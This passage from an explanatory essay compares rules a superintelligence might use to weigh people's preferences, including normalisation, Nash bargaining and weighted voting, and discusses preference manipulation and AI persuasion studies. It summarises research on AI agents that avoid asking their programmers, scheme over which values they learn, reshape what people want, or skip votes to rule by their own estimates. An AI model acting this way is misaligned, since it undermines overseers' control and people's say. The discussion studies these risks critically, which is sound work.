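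Relaxing one condition leads them to measure the range over the options actually available, while relaxing another leads them to measure it over everything possible in the setting. This choice can change which option wins, as in an example they adapt from Pearce about five children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only x and y count, all five children's preferences have equal weight, and x wins by four to one. If the range also includes the possibility that each of the other four dies, one more toy is a tiny part of it. Even if that toy were worth a thousandth of the gap between the best life and death, x would gain 0.004 from the four children and lose about 1 from the fifth, so y would win.

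Counting only the available options also brings back cycles. With two options, the zero-to-one rule is the same as majority rule, so Ada, Ben and Cleo's pairwise votes on the park, the school and the clinic would again form a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every rule of their type has this problem if it uses only the options available in each decision. They prefer to measure spread over all the decisions that might arise, which also allows some decisions to matter more to a person than others.

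But somebody then has to say which decisions might arise and how likely each one is. Adding an outrageous option that nobody intends to carry out can change the result. Suppose the list for the shared place included demolishing the forty's homes, which would cost each of them 9 units and leave the sixty unaffected. The forty's range would triple, so their loss from the permanent change would count a third as much, and the change would pass by 60 to about 13. Peitler and Schlag similarly object to a rule in which the planner supplies the list, because the planner could justify nearly any decision by picking the right options.

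If the list of options is long enough to include impossible ones, a wish that nobody can act on can reduce a person's influence. Suppose two people have the same preferences about everything on Earth, and their best and worst earthly outcomes are 10 units apart. One of them also wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars, which adds 90 units to their range. Nobody can do anything about the stars, so the two people behave identically. Yet under range normalisation, a local decision worth 3 units to each of them counts as 0.3 for the person without the wish and 0.03 for the person with it. Leaving out impossible options would solve this case, but a superintelligence might be able to fulfil many wishes that now seem idle.

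### Fair shares or true sizes

Peitler and Schlag also show how normalising changes a decision that economists usually make by adding up dollars. A shop can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everybody $30. The single price costs students $7,500 in total and benefits adults by $18,750, so it is better in dollar terms. On a zero-to-one scale, where 1 is the benefit people would get if the product were free, students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 and adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. If there are as many students as adults, separate prices are better on this scale. Normalising in effect counts people instead of dollars, which makes it attractive where wealth is unequal.

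This doesn't show that the zero-to-one scale measures the strength of anyone's preferences correctly. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if utility measures strength of preference, the zero-to-one rule is the only way to compare it between people. They reply that this is clearly false, since variance normalisation and other rules also allow the comparison. The rule is also hard to believe as a claim about people's minds, because it implies that the most easy-going person and the most anxious person care equally about the gap between the best and worst things that could happen to them.

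Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate that claim from two others that are easier to defend. Even if one person has vastly stronger preferences than everyone else (a "utility monster", as philosophers say), it may be unfair to let that person control the outcome. And if there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, people can still adopt a common scale to reach an agreement. Both are reasons to give people equal influence, so they support normalisation as a form of fairness, not as a measurement. The forty could then reasonably ask why they should accept an equal share if they really do have more to lose.

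Thomas Cederborg, who warned about an obedient AI in the hands of a bare majority, also opposes summing normalised utilities. One concern is that normalising limits how much any one person's suffering can count, but not how many people can be on the other side. Suppose a superintelligence could torture someone whom 1,000 fanatics regard as a heretic, and each fanatic's satisfaction is worth 0.002 on a zero-to-one scale. Torture is the worst thing that could happen to the victim, so avoiding it is worth at most 1. The fanatics' satisfaction adds up to 2, so the sum favours torture.

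The superintelligence could ignore preferences about other people's lives, but then it would also ignore the wish that everyone should have basic rights. It could ignore only the wish to harm people, if it could tell that wish apart from others such as the wish for higher status, which requires other people to have less status. Or it could refuse to leave anyone worse off than some starting point, as bargaining does.

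### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash published his solution to the bargaining problem in 1950. It starts from a default, the outcome if nobody agrees to anything. Only options that are at least as good as the default for everyone are allowed. Among these, the rule picks the one with the largest product of gains,

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ),

where dᵢ is person i's utility from the default.

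The rule doesn't depend on anyone's unit or zero point. Multiplying Rosa's utilities by ten multiplies every option's product by ten, so the order stays the same, and her zero point cancels out of each gain. In the paperclips and staples case, the rule sensibly picks the coin toss, because the toss raises each person's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, while a certain win for either would leave the other worse off than the fight would.

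The product and the sum can rank options differently. Compared with the default, option A gives one person 2 units and another 10, while option B gives them 4 and 6. A has the larger sum, by 12 to 10, but B has the larger product, by 24 to 20. Moving from A to B doubles the first person's gain and cuts the second person's by 40%, and the product depends on these proportional changes.

The result changes if the default is instead the worst possible outcome. The first person cares about suffering everywhere and considers this outcome 10,000 units worse than the old default. The second person cares only about what happens nearby and considers it just 2 units worse. The gains become 10,002 and 12 under A, and 10,004 and 8 under B. A now wins because the product of its gains is about 120,000, compared with 80,000 for B. Choosing B over A still gives the first person 2 more units, but this raises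 their gain by only 0.02%, while it reduces the second person's gain by a third. The first person now has almost no influence over the choice because they care about everyone's suffering.

On a yes-or-no question, the default decides the outcome. If the default is to leave the place alone, any one of the forty can block the permanent change, even someone who would lose only a thousandth of a unit. If the default is the change, any one of the sixty can insist on it. Bargaining is more useful when there are other options, such as making the change and giving the forty new homes that more than make up for their loss. Bargaining over many questions at once also helps, because people can give way on the ones that matter less to them.

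Using the present situation as the default protects whatever people have now, including things they shouldn't have. A commenter on the CEV post gives the example of someone who has kidnapped and enslaved another person. Freeing the slave would make the kidnapper worse off, so the rule would forbid it. If the default is what would happen in a fight, the strong start with an advantage, and everybody has a reason to threaten to make the fight worse.

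The default could also be one of the worst outcomes imaginable for everyone. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes a version of the rule that measures gains from such a default, for example the death of every member of society. Almost any option is then allowed, and no single person can easily block a proposal, except perhaps someone who would prefer extinction.

But the result then depends on how much people value their lives. Suppose everyone's death is 100 units below leaving the place alone, on each person's own scale. The permanent change raises each supporter's gain over the default by 1% and lowers each opponent's by 3%. The product of everyone's gains falls to about 0.54 of its previous value, so the change fails. If death is instead 1,000 units below for the forty opponents, the change lowers their gains by only 0.3%, and the product rises to about 1.61 times its previous value.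 The change now passes because the opponents value their lives more, though nobody feels any differently about the place. When the default is far worse than the options, Nash bargaining is in effect another normalisation rule, which measures each preference against the person's distance from the default.

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) explain why the rules are so closely related. They call people's utilities comparable if there is a common unit, a change that adds the same amount to everyone's utility. In their main example, people choose between gambles over sums of money. If the unit is a small shift of probability from the lowest prize to the highest, adding up everyone's gains gives the zero-to-one rule. If the unit is instead an increase in the chances of all the prizes except the lowest by the same factor, adding up the gains gives Nash's product,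 measured from the lowest prize. They prove that when preferences are varied enough, every rule with a common unit adds up rescaled utilities, multiplies gains or does some mixture of the two.

Nash bargaining needs no evidence about whose preferences are stronger, but it treats doubling Rosa's gain over the default as equal to doubling Karl's. Caradonna and Raines say that a common unit need not match what people feel, and that choosing between several valid units takes further economic or moral considerations. Such a unit also has to be something everybody wants more of. Money might work, but the permanent change can't, because the sixty want it and the forty don't.

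### Deep Democracy

Tyler John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Some people will be unable to build AGI around their own values. Others will refuse because it would be coercive, or because a race in which everyone tried it would waste a great deal. John thinks they should all want AGI to follow a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". Ordinary elections don't qualify, because 51% of voters can decide everything.

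John argues that Deep Democracy would give even a value that hardly anyone shares some place in the future. It would also hedge against moral error. If the best possible futures are vastly better than the rest and nobody is sure which they are, giving every outlook some influence makes it more likely that at least part of the future will be extremely good.

A reader asked how this would work if 1% of people cared about the suffering of wild animals and 49% wanted to spread nature. John replied that directly opposed wishes would partly cancel out, but that people could usually find a compromise, such as spreading nature without sentient animals or improving the animals' lives. This is plausible when people can satisfy their values in different places or in different ways, but less so for the sixty and the forty, who share one place.

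John leans towards Nash bargaining. It gives everyone's values equal weight and takes account of how strongly people hold them, without requiring comparisons between people. But John dislikes that multiplying gains makes a person's strongest preferences count for little more than their weakest. Raising someone's gain from 1 to 2 has the same effect on the product as raising it from 10 to 20, though the second improvement is ten times as large to that person. John therefore thinks quadratic voting may do better, and that more people understand it, even if its theoretical basis is less elegant. Its voice credits can keep votes in proportion to such differences and need no default, but the result depends heavily on what else is on the ballot.

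Fin Moorhouse (finm on the Effective Altruism Forum) thought Deep Democracy was close to good by definition, because until someone has to specify a system, everyone can agree with responding to people's values. John had called the ideal basically equivalent to an enlightened form of preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy people's preferences as much as possible overall. Moorhouse objected that the Nash outcome almost never maximises total utility and can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the maximum.

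Suppose 1,000 people are dividing a resource, everyone gets nothing by default, and one person gets a million times as much utility from each share as anyone else does. The product of their utilities is largest when everyone gets a thousandth of the resource, but total utility is then only about a thousandth of what it would be if that one person took everything.

John accepted that maximising the product of people's gains can give a drastically different result from maximising total utility. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, so it gives extra priority to those who have gained least. John's aim was a fair compromise between moral outlooks, not an approximation to the largest total. This answers the objection, but someone who believes utilities can be compared and wants the largest total would have to accept a possibly enormous loss for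 the sake of fairness.

Moorhouse suggested relying more on trade, which already lets people give up what they value less for what they value more, and redistributing wealth so that the poor could take part. John strongly agreed, particularly if people start out with roughly equal wealth. Trade could even settle whether to make the permanent change, if the sixty could offer the forty enough to accept it. But someone must again set the default first, by deciding whether the sixty have to pay for the change or the forty have to pay to prevent it.

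A harder objection concerns people who think an issue has astronomically high stakes. Moorhouse accepts that majority rule, even with protection for minorities, probably gives their views too little weight, but doubts there is any especially neutral way to decide when such a belief should earn someone more influence.

The rules treat such a person very differently. Suppose one of the forty is convinced the permanent change would doom a trillion future people. Range normalisation caps the weight of this conviction at 1 and shrinks the person's other preferences almost to nothing. Under quadratic voting with money, the conviction gets as many votes as the person can afford. Under Nash bargaining, with leaving the place alone as the default, it gives the person a veto, but a neighbour who dislikes the colour of the new buildings gets one too. A superintelligence could correct a mistaken prediction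 by checking whether the change would really doom anyone, but it couldn't use such a check to settle a disagreement about how much people who don't yet exist should matter.

John conceded that no fully neutral method can combine people's preferences while respecting their strength, but thought that some methods are much more neutral than others and would win much broader consent. That answers anyone who prefers majority rule for its neutrality, because giving enormous stakes no extra weight, as majority rule does, isn't neutral either. Broad consent is most likely if people choose the rule before they know which questions will come up, because once the sixty and the forty know that the permanent change is next, each side can work out which scale would let it win.

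## Changing what people want in order to gain weight

Agreeing on a scale in advance doesn't stop the sixty from changing the preferences it measures. A superintelligence that detected every lie would catch a supporter who cared 1 unit about the permanent change but claimed to care 2. But if the supporter had come to care 2 units, the claim would be true.

The honest total is 120 to 60 against the change. Any one of the following would reverse it.

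| What changes | How much it has to change |
|---|---|
| All sixty supporters care more | From 1 unit to just over 2 |
| Twenty of the supporters care more | From 1 unit to just over 4 |
| One supporter cares more | From 1 unit to just over 61 |
| All forty opponents care less | From 3 units to just under 1.5 |
| Opponents become indifferent | 21 of the forty |
| Opponents become supporters with 1 unit each | 16 of the forty |
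| New supporters arrive with 1 unit each | 61 people |
| New supporters arrive with 3 units each | 21 people |

A better formula can't remove the temptation to intensify one's own preferences. If a rule treats everyone alike and depends only on people's present preferences, and the change fails when the sixty have 1 unit each at stake and the forty have 3 each but passes when all 100 have 3, then the sixty can win by tripling the strength of their preferences. Majority rule avoids this only because it passes the change in both cases, so it never protects the forty.

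### Learning to care more

A supporter could strengthen their own preference by spending every evening with other supporters, reading only about the benefits of the change and planning their life around it. One person has little reason to do this, since caring more makes defeat hurt more and a lone supporter would need to reach 61 units to change the result. The sixty would do better if an organisation got them all to do it together. The organisation could also teach them to care about one another, since sympathy within a side adds to its total.

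In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) ask when an AGI would deliberately rewrite its own goals. They think three conditions would usually have to hold: the AGI must expect the rewrite to serve its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of what it wants. An agent usually does best by keeping its goals and changing only its behaviour, unless others respond to the goals themselves.

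People seldom meet the last condition, because others can't see exactly how much they care. A superintelligence that measured intensity accurately would remove that obstacle, so people would gain nothing by lying about how much they care and would have more to gain by actually changing what they want.

In one of Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them would find anything under $80 unbearable, the other will probably settle for $20. If both agents feel that way, they get nothing. Weighted voting has a similar problem. If all 100 people triple their intensity, the change still fails, now by 360 to 180, but each disappointed supporter misses out on 3 units instead of 1.

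Suppose nobody can feel more strongly than 10 units and everyone reaches that limit. The change then passes by 600 to 400, the same count as when everyone lies about their preferences on a ten-point scale, but now people really do feel that strongly. The change produces a net gain of 200 units by their new preferences and a net loss of 60 by their old ones, and adding up utilities can't settle which set of preferences should count.

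Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström point out that an agent might also arrange to switch back to its old goals after getting what it wanted. Similarly, a supporter could take a drug that made the change seem vital until the count was over. A superintelligence could reasonably ignore a preference that it expected to disappear soon after the count.

The effects of upbringing last longer. If 21 children grow up wanting the change as much as the forty dread it, the change passes by 123 to 120. The children have done nothing dishonest, and their parents may not have either, since most people who teach a child to love a religion or a landscape aren't thinking about votes.

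### Inflaming other people

Someone who stirs up other people's desires benefits from the extra weight their votes get, without sharing their disappointment if they lose. A builder who would profit from the change could pay for a campaign that made the sixty long for it, and if the change were still rejected, the sixty would be left miserable.

Insults may strengthen supporters' preferences more than promises do. *Confronting Core Issues* used GPT-3, an early language model, to generate arguments against each participant's most deeply held political positions. Participants moved further towards their own side only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. The builder might therefore do best to hire people to pose as opponents and abuse the supporters.

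### Acquiring a stake

When votes depend on stakes, people can gain voting weight by arranging to have more to lose. A supporter of a proposed change could borrow money to open a café that will fail unless the change goes ahead.

Betting is an easier way to gain weight. Suppose each of the sixty supporters bets an outsider slightly more than half a unit, at even odds, that the change will pass. Each supporter now gains over 1.5 units if it passes and loses over 0.5 if it fails, so each has a stake of more than 2. That is enough to pass the change, so the sixty also win their bets.

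But the outsiders have acquired an equal stake on the other side. If they get votes in proportion to it, as the all-affected principle requires, the bets cancel out and the change fails. The café is a harder case, because its owner's loss would be real and nobody would gain a matching amount. The forty could respond by building new houses that the change would ruin. Both sides would then spend money to make the decision more painful.

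### Utility monsters and copied minds

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster, which might get 100 units of pleasure from an apple that would give an ordinary person 1. He used it to object to utilitarianism, which seems to require everybody to sacrifice themselves to the monster. In the running example, a newcomer who would gain 61 units from the change could get it passed.

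Whether a being is a utility monster depends on the scale used. On a zero-to-one scale, the newcomer counts for no more than Rosa. That solves the problem if there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger. But if the newcomer's pleasure really is 100 times as strong as a person's, the scale just leaves out 99% of it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people could create such beings as software. They call them super-beneficiaries, which the explanatory page *Super-beneficiaries* defines as beings "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". One reason to think they are possible is that digital hardware runs millions of times faster than neurons. Angell argues for giving heavier votes to people who will live longer with a decision. By that argument, a digital mind that lived through a thousand years of experience in one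 calendar year would get a very large weight.

Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't fully avoid the difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom point out that on most reasonable views, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and scarce resources.

A critic objects in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* that the paper seems to confuse one mind outweighing a human with many minds outweighing humanity together. The distinction matters for voting because a cap on each mind's weight doesn't prevent many minds from dominating the vote together. Sixty-one copies of an ordinary supporter would pass the change by 121 to 120. One person, one vote is no safer, since the forty could get a majority by adding 21 copies of themselves. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* predicts that if digital beings had the vote, they would quickly hold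 almost all voting power through numbers alone.

### Removing opponents

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways people could influence an AI that follows society's combined values. The AI's designers might count only their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people to their own advantage, as politicians do when they gerrymander districts. After the design is complete, people might kill rivals, force them to assimilate, raise one side's birth rate, or mass-produce AI voters.

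In his most alarming example, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, while another invests in weapons. The second country then kills the first country's entire population, and the AI adopts the attackers' values. In the running example, the sixty would have to kill 21 of the forty, since the remaining 19 would have only 57 units at stake.

Past genocides have already changed the mix of preferences among living people. Baum argues that without them, Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity, and that they tend to place more value on nature and future generations. An AI that counts only the living therefore gives the conquerors' descendants more weight than they would otherwise have had.

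Baum defines manipulation so broadly that it includes teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage, so some manipulations are good. But people can't identify the good ones by consulting society's combined values, because the manipulation may already have changed those values. Baum concludes that the standard for judging manipulation has to come from somewhere else. This is a serious problem for deference, because if a superintelligence asked the 100 people to vote on which changes in preference should count, the sixty could approve their own.

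### A superintelligence that makes people easier to satisfy

A superintelligence could also manipulate preferences without favouring either side. Suppose its designers score it by adding the units of everyone who gets their way and subtracting the units of everyone who doesn't. Leaving the place alone scores 120 − 60 = 60. If the superintelligence first talks the sixty people who want change out of wanting it, leaving the place alone scores 120. If it makes all 100 people want the place left alone by 10 units each, it scores 1,000 for the same outcome.

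Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, examines a related incentive in an AI that learns its values from people. His agent considers it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which to value. Suppose it foresees that they will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would scheme to get the answer "cake".

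Armstrong's agent manipulates what it learns because some goals are easier to achieve than others. The superintelligence in the example manipulates what people want for the same reason.

Armstrong proposes that no action by the agent should predictably shift its estimate of which values are correct, whatever else turns out to be true. An agent that expects to hear "cake" must then act as if it had already heard it. This works for a learner, but a superintelligence that advises voters could foresee the effect of nearly everything it told them, so a ban on predictable influence would stop it from warning the forty about a danger to their health. If it instead acted as if they had already heard the warning, it would be following the choice they would make if warned rather than the one they actually make.

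His other proposal is an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing them. A superintelligence could similarly serve whatever preferences people have at the time, with no reward for changing them. That would remove its motive to change what people want, but it could still do so as a side effect of something else, because it would have no reason to avoid it.

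### How persuasive AI is now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

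For the permanent change to pass, 16 of the forty, or 40%, would have to become mild supporters. If the forty were as easy to persuade as those participants, an AI would convert about 19 of them and the change would pass by 79 to 63. Human persuaders would convert 10 to 14, too few for it to pass. The forty would probably be harder to persuade, because they have a lot to lose and the participants who switched may have been only mildly opposed.

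When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for ordinary politics, where people vote again, but not if people vote on an irreversible change the day after AI systems try to persuade them.

Another experiment suggests that hidden persuasion is much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted attitudes by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21 points. Since chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation, Velez and his colleagues conclude that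 survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also argues that the effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world.

A superintelligence that ran a vote would have good reason to discuss the question openly with everybody, so the 21-point figure may be more relevant. A shift of that size would convert about eight of the forty, half the number needed for the change.

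All these figures measure the direction of people's opinions, not their intensity. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes closer to measuring intensity because it looks at confidence. In an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 tried either to strengthen or to weaken their existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. It made them less confident, for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. If intensity works the same way, making the forty care half as much would be easier than making the sixty care twice as much, and either would reverse the result. But confidence and intensity can differ, since a parent may be unsure whether the change would harm a child and still care more about it than anyone else does.

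Giving money is a better sign of intensity because it costs the giver something. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave an average of 14.7 pence more than those who talked to professional canvassers. More of them donated, and those who did gave more. But after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

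AI conversations can also produce sizeable changes in political behaviour, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). If a superintelligence infers how strongly people care from what they do, a campaign could raise the weight of its supporters' votes by getting them to sign petitions and donate, even if they cared no more than before.

### Caps and equal budgets

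A cap on voting weight protects against a lone fanatic or a utility monster, but it can make manipulation by a majority easier. Suppose nobody's weight can exceed 1.6. The forty still win, by 64 to 60, but the sixty could now reverse the result by caring roughly 7% more. Without the cap, they had to care twice as much. A cap below 1.5 would let the change pass with no manipulation.

With equal budgets, people can still gain by caring more about one question than about others, though they lose influence over the others. In the quadratic vote on the change and two roads, the forty won by 362 votes to 346. The change would pass if each of the sixty came to care roughly 7% more about it than about either road. If the vote covered only one question, nobody could gain by caring more, because equal budgets would then amount to majority rule.

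Neither remedy deals with copied minds unless all the copies share one weight or budget. Sharing would make copying useless for winning votes, but it would be unfair to copies that had lived apart for years and become different people who hadn't asked to share a vote. It also wouldn't stop anyone from creating new minds that weren't copies.

### Judging where a preference came from

A superintelligence could use considered preferences, meaning what people would want if they were calm, well informed and had time to think. This should remove much of the effect of insults and false claims. It would do less to remove the effect of upbringing, because the 21 children might still love the change after years of reflection. Baum notes that extrapolating people's values may avoid some kinds of manipulation but invite others. For example, people could try to influence what counts as proper reflection.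 If the superintelligence decided that itself, it would be relying on its own view of good judgement.

The superintelligence could also discount preferences that people adopted to gain an advantage, by asking whether they would hold those preferences if intensity carried no extra weight. If everyone believed that it would do this reliably, few would bother to train themselves to want things more strongly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström apply the same logic to blackmail, where an agent that visibly can't bear to give in becomes a poor target. They also admit that blackmail is hard to define. Someone who won't accept less than $80 of the $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but a barista who won't sell a coffee for less than $3.95 doesn't.

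Motives for caring are just as hard to sort. A civil rights movement deliberately teaches people to feel an injustice more strongly, partly because strong feelings win votes. The superintelligence may also discount the preferences of people who did not scheme. The 21 children and the supporters whom the builder stirred up would be truly disappointed because of what somebody else did to them.

The superintelligence could use people's preferences and stakes as they stood on a fixed date before anybody proposed the change. This would exclude later bets, campaigns and copies without requiring any judgement about motives. But whoever planned the proposal would know about it first and could prepare before that date. A fixed date would also preserve the effects of every earlier manipulation and ignore what people learned afterwards, even if the forty discovered that the change would damage their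 health.

Baum suggests a hybrid that gives up some deference, in which an AI could mainly aim for the greatest total well-being and follow people's values only where doing so would reduce that total slightly. That might save the forty from a manipulated vote, but it would give people the least say over the decisions with the highest stakes. Baum concedes that people could manipulate the hybrid too, by changing how intensely beings can feel.

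A less drastic compromise is to fix the weights at an early date but let people change their votes until the count. Each of the sixty would keep a weight of 1 however passionate they became, and the forty could still respond to new arguments. But an opponent who switched sides would bring a weight of 3, so the sixty would need only 11 converts instead of 16. That is 27.5% of the forty, and some of the human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments exceeded that rate without help from AI.

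## Whether a vote is still needed when the superintelligence can estimate the result

A superintelligence that could work out how much each of the 100 people cared about the permanent change could probably also tell who was for it and who was against. It would then know, before anyone voted, that the change would lose by 120 to 60. The argument that this makes voting pointless has four steps:

1. Weighting votes by intensity or stake requires an estimate for each person.
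2. Anyone who can estimate how much a person cares can also estimate which side that person is on.
3. With both estimates for everybody, the superintelligence can calculate the result, so the ballots tell it nothing new.
4. A vote that provides no new information serves no purpose.

If all four steps hold, the superintelligence should skip the vote. It would then be ruling people according to its own calculations about them instead of deferring to them.

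*Superintelligence voting*, a short blog post from Technically Exists, describes a system in which voters submit ballots in any form they like and the superintelligence uses these and everything else it knows to pick the best winner. The post argues that no other method could be more accurate, because the superintelligence would notice a better one and use it. Some people would drop the ballots too, because they think voting suits groups whose members act strategically and can't see into one another's minds. They think a superintelligence could settle disagreements about facts by pooling everyone's evidence, and those about values by adding up everyone's utilities.

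The post's proof establishes less than it seems to, because it assumes that there is a best winner and that the superintelligence wants to find it. Without a common unit of utility, the best winner may depend on the choice of scale. Even according to the post, the method would probably be disastrous if people adopted it before they knew how to make AI pursue the goals they intend. The proof is also no reason to abolish ballots, because if asking people were the most accurate method for some question, the superintelligence would have to ask them.

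### Size without direction

Brighouse and Fleurbaey anticipated the second and third steps. They answered that a vote is still needed because stakes show how strongly a decision affects people's interests, but not whether it helps or harms them.

The reply holds for rough measures of stake. People who live near the shared place have more at stake than people far away, but an assessor can't tell from their addresses whether they want the change. The reply fails for the exact weights in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem. To calculate one, an assessor has to subtract how well one option serves a person from how well the other does, and the sign of the result shows which option is better for that person. An assessor who gives Karl a weight of 3 because he would lose 3 units from the change already knows that the change is worse for him.

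Still, a superintelligence could know which option is better for Karl without knowing how he will vote. He might support the change because he thinks the sixty deserve it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also hold that only people who can't represent their own interests, such as young children, should have trustees. A superintelligence that filled in Karl's ballot would be treating a competent adult as someone who needs a trustee. This second reply is better because it applies even if the superintelligence knows everything. But it is about respect, so it challenges the fourth step of the argument rather than the third.

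### How much the intensities are worth

The estimates would be unnecessary if unweighted ballots nearly always gave a good result. Computer scientists measure how much a voting rule loses from missing information by its distortion. This is the best possible total utility divided by the total utility the rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with what people have reported, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

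Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, begin with two options, A and B. Nobody's utility for either is below zero, and each person's two utilities sum to 1. Someone can value the options at 0.5 each, or at 1 and 0, but nobody can value anything at 1,000. Suppose that a share p of n people prefer A, and that p is at least one half, so A wins. Each of A's supporters values it at 0.5 or more, while the others may value it at 0. A's total is therefore at least

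p·n/2.

Everyone's utilities together sum to n, so B's total is at most n − p·n/2. Dividing the first total by the second shows that the majority's choice achieves at least

p / (2 − p)

of the best total. When the vote is almost tied, this is one third, which is a distortion of 3. It happens when A's supporters are nearly indifferent and B's supporters care as much as the scale allows. For a 60–40 split the floor is three-sevenths, or about 43%.

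The running example fits this scale if each unit becomes a gap of one third between the values of the two options. The sixty then value the change at 2/3 and leaving the place alone at 1/3, while the forty value the change at 0 and leaving the place alone at 1. The change totals 40 and leaving the place alone totals 60, so majority rule, which picks the change, achieves two-thirds of the best total.

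The one-third floor relies on a modest comparison of utility between people, because it requires each person's utilities to sum to 1. According to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), people's rankings provide little information about total welfare without this or a similar restriction. If one opponent could lose a million units of utility, for example, the majority's choice might achieve almost none of the highest possible total welfare.

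More options make the worst case much worse. Suppose n voters choose among m options and the option with the most first places wins. The winner has at least n/m supporters who value it at 1/m or more, so its total could be as low as about n/m², while another option's total might be close to n. With ten options, this rule guarantees only a hundredth of the best total. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) restates the known result that no rule using only rankings and no chance can improve on this order of magnitude.

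A little information about intensity can greatly reduce distortion. Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, treat voters and options as points in space, with each voter's loss equal to their distance from the winner. With two options and no information about intensity, the distortion is again 3. If each voter also reports whether the other option is at least 2.4 times as far away as their favourite, it falls to 1.83. Knowing how only the people with strong preferences would vote can even be better than knowing which side everyone is on. If the strong voters are those for whom the other option is at least twice as far away as their favourite, their votes alone reduce the distortion to 2.

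Exact relative strengths reduce it to about 1.41, and no rule of this kind can do better. In this model, the remaining loss arises because voters report how their own two distances compare, but there is no common unit for comparing one voter's distances with another's.

These gains require people to report their intensities honestly. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies ballots on which voters rank the options and mark their strong preferences. Two friends might both rank pizza above steak and steak above a burger, but a vegetarian would prefer pizza to steak far more strongly. The worst case can fall below 3 if everyone marks every strong preference, but it stays at 3 if marking is optional, because voters might not mark any. So a superintelligence's estimates would be most useful where people can't or won't report how much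 they care.

### What AI learns from people's choices

Developers already train AI systems on people's choices, usually without asking how strongly people feel. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a single scoring model to all the comparisons, then train the AI to score well. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility this method can lose when people want different things.

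In their model people sometimes choose the option they like less. A person chooses x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u(x) and u(y) are the person's utilities and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. Someone who hardly cares chooses almost at random, while someone who cares a great deal almost always chooses the same way, so the mistakes carry information about intensity. If β is 1 in the running example, each of the sixty chooses the change 73% of the time and each of the forty 5% of the time. Only about 46% of all choices favour the change, so it loses. If β is 3, the figures are 95% and nearly zero, and the change wins with 57%. People who choose more reliably reveal less about how much they care.

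This works only because the model assumes that the same gap in utility leads everyone to make mistakes at the same rate, which provides a common unit for comparing people's preferences. If the forty were simply more decisive than the sixty, the formula would wrongly count their decisiveness as strong feeling.

Even if the assumption is true, much of the possible average utility can still be lost. Suppose about 2.5% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. If β is 5, every comparison comes out about 50–50. The special option provides 2.5 times as much average utility as any other, but no one can tell from the comparisons which option it is. Gölz and colleagues prove that with a β of 5, one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best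 average utility.

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback usually keep the AI close to its original behaviour, and the worst-case loss can then grow exponentially with β. Nash learning instead looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted mix, and it achieves the best possible guarantee. But no method can recover information that people's choices never contained, so a superintelligence would need other evidence about how strongly they felt.

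### How well AI predicts people

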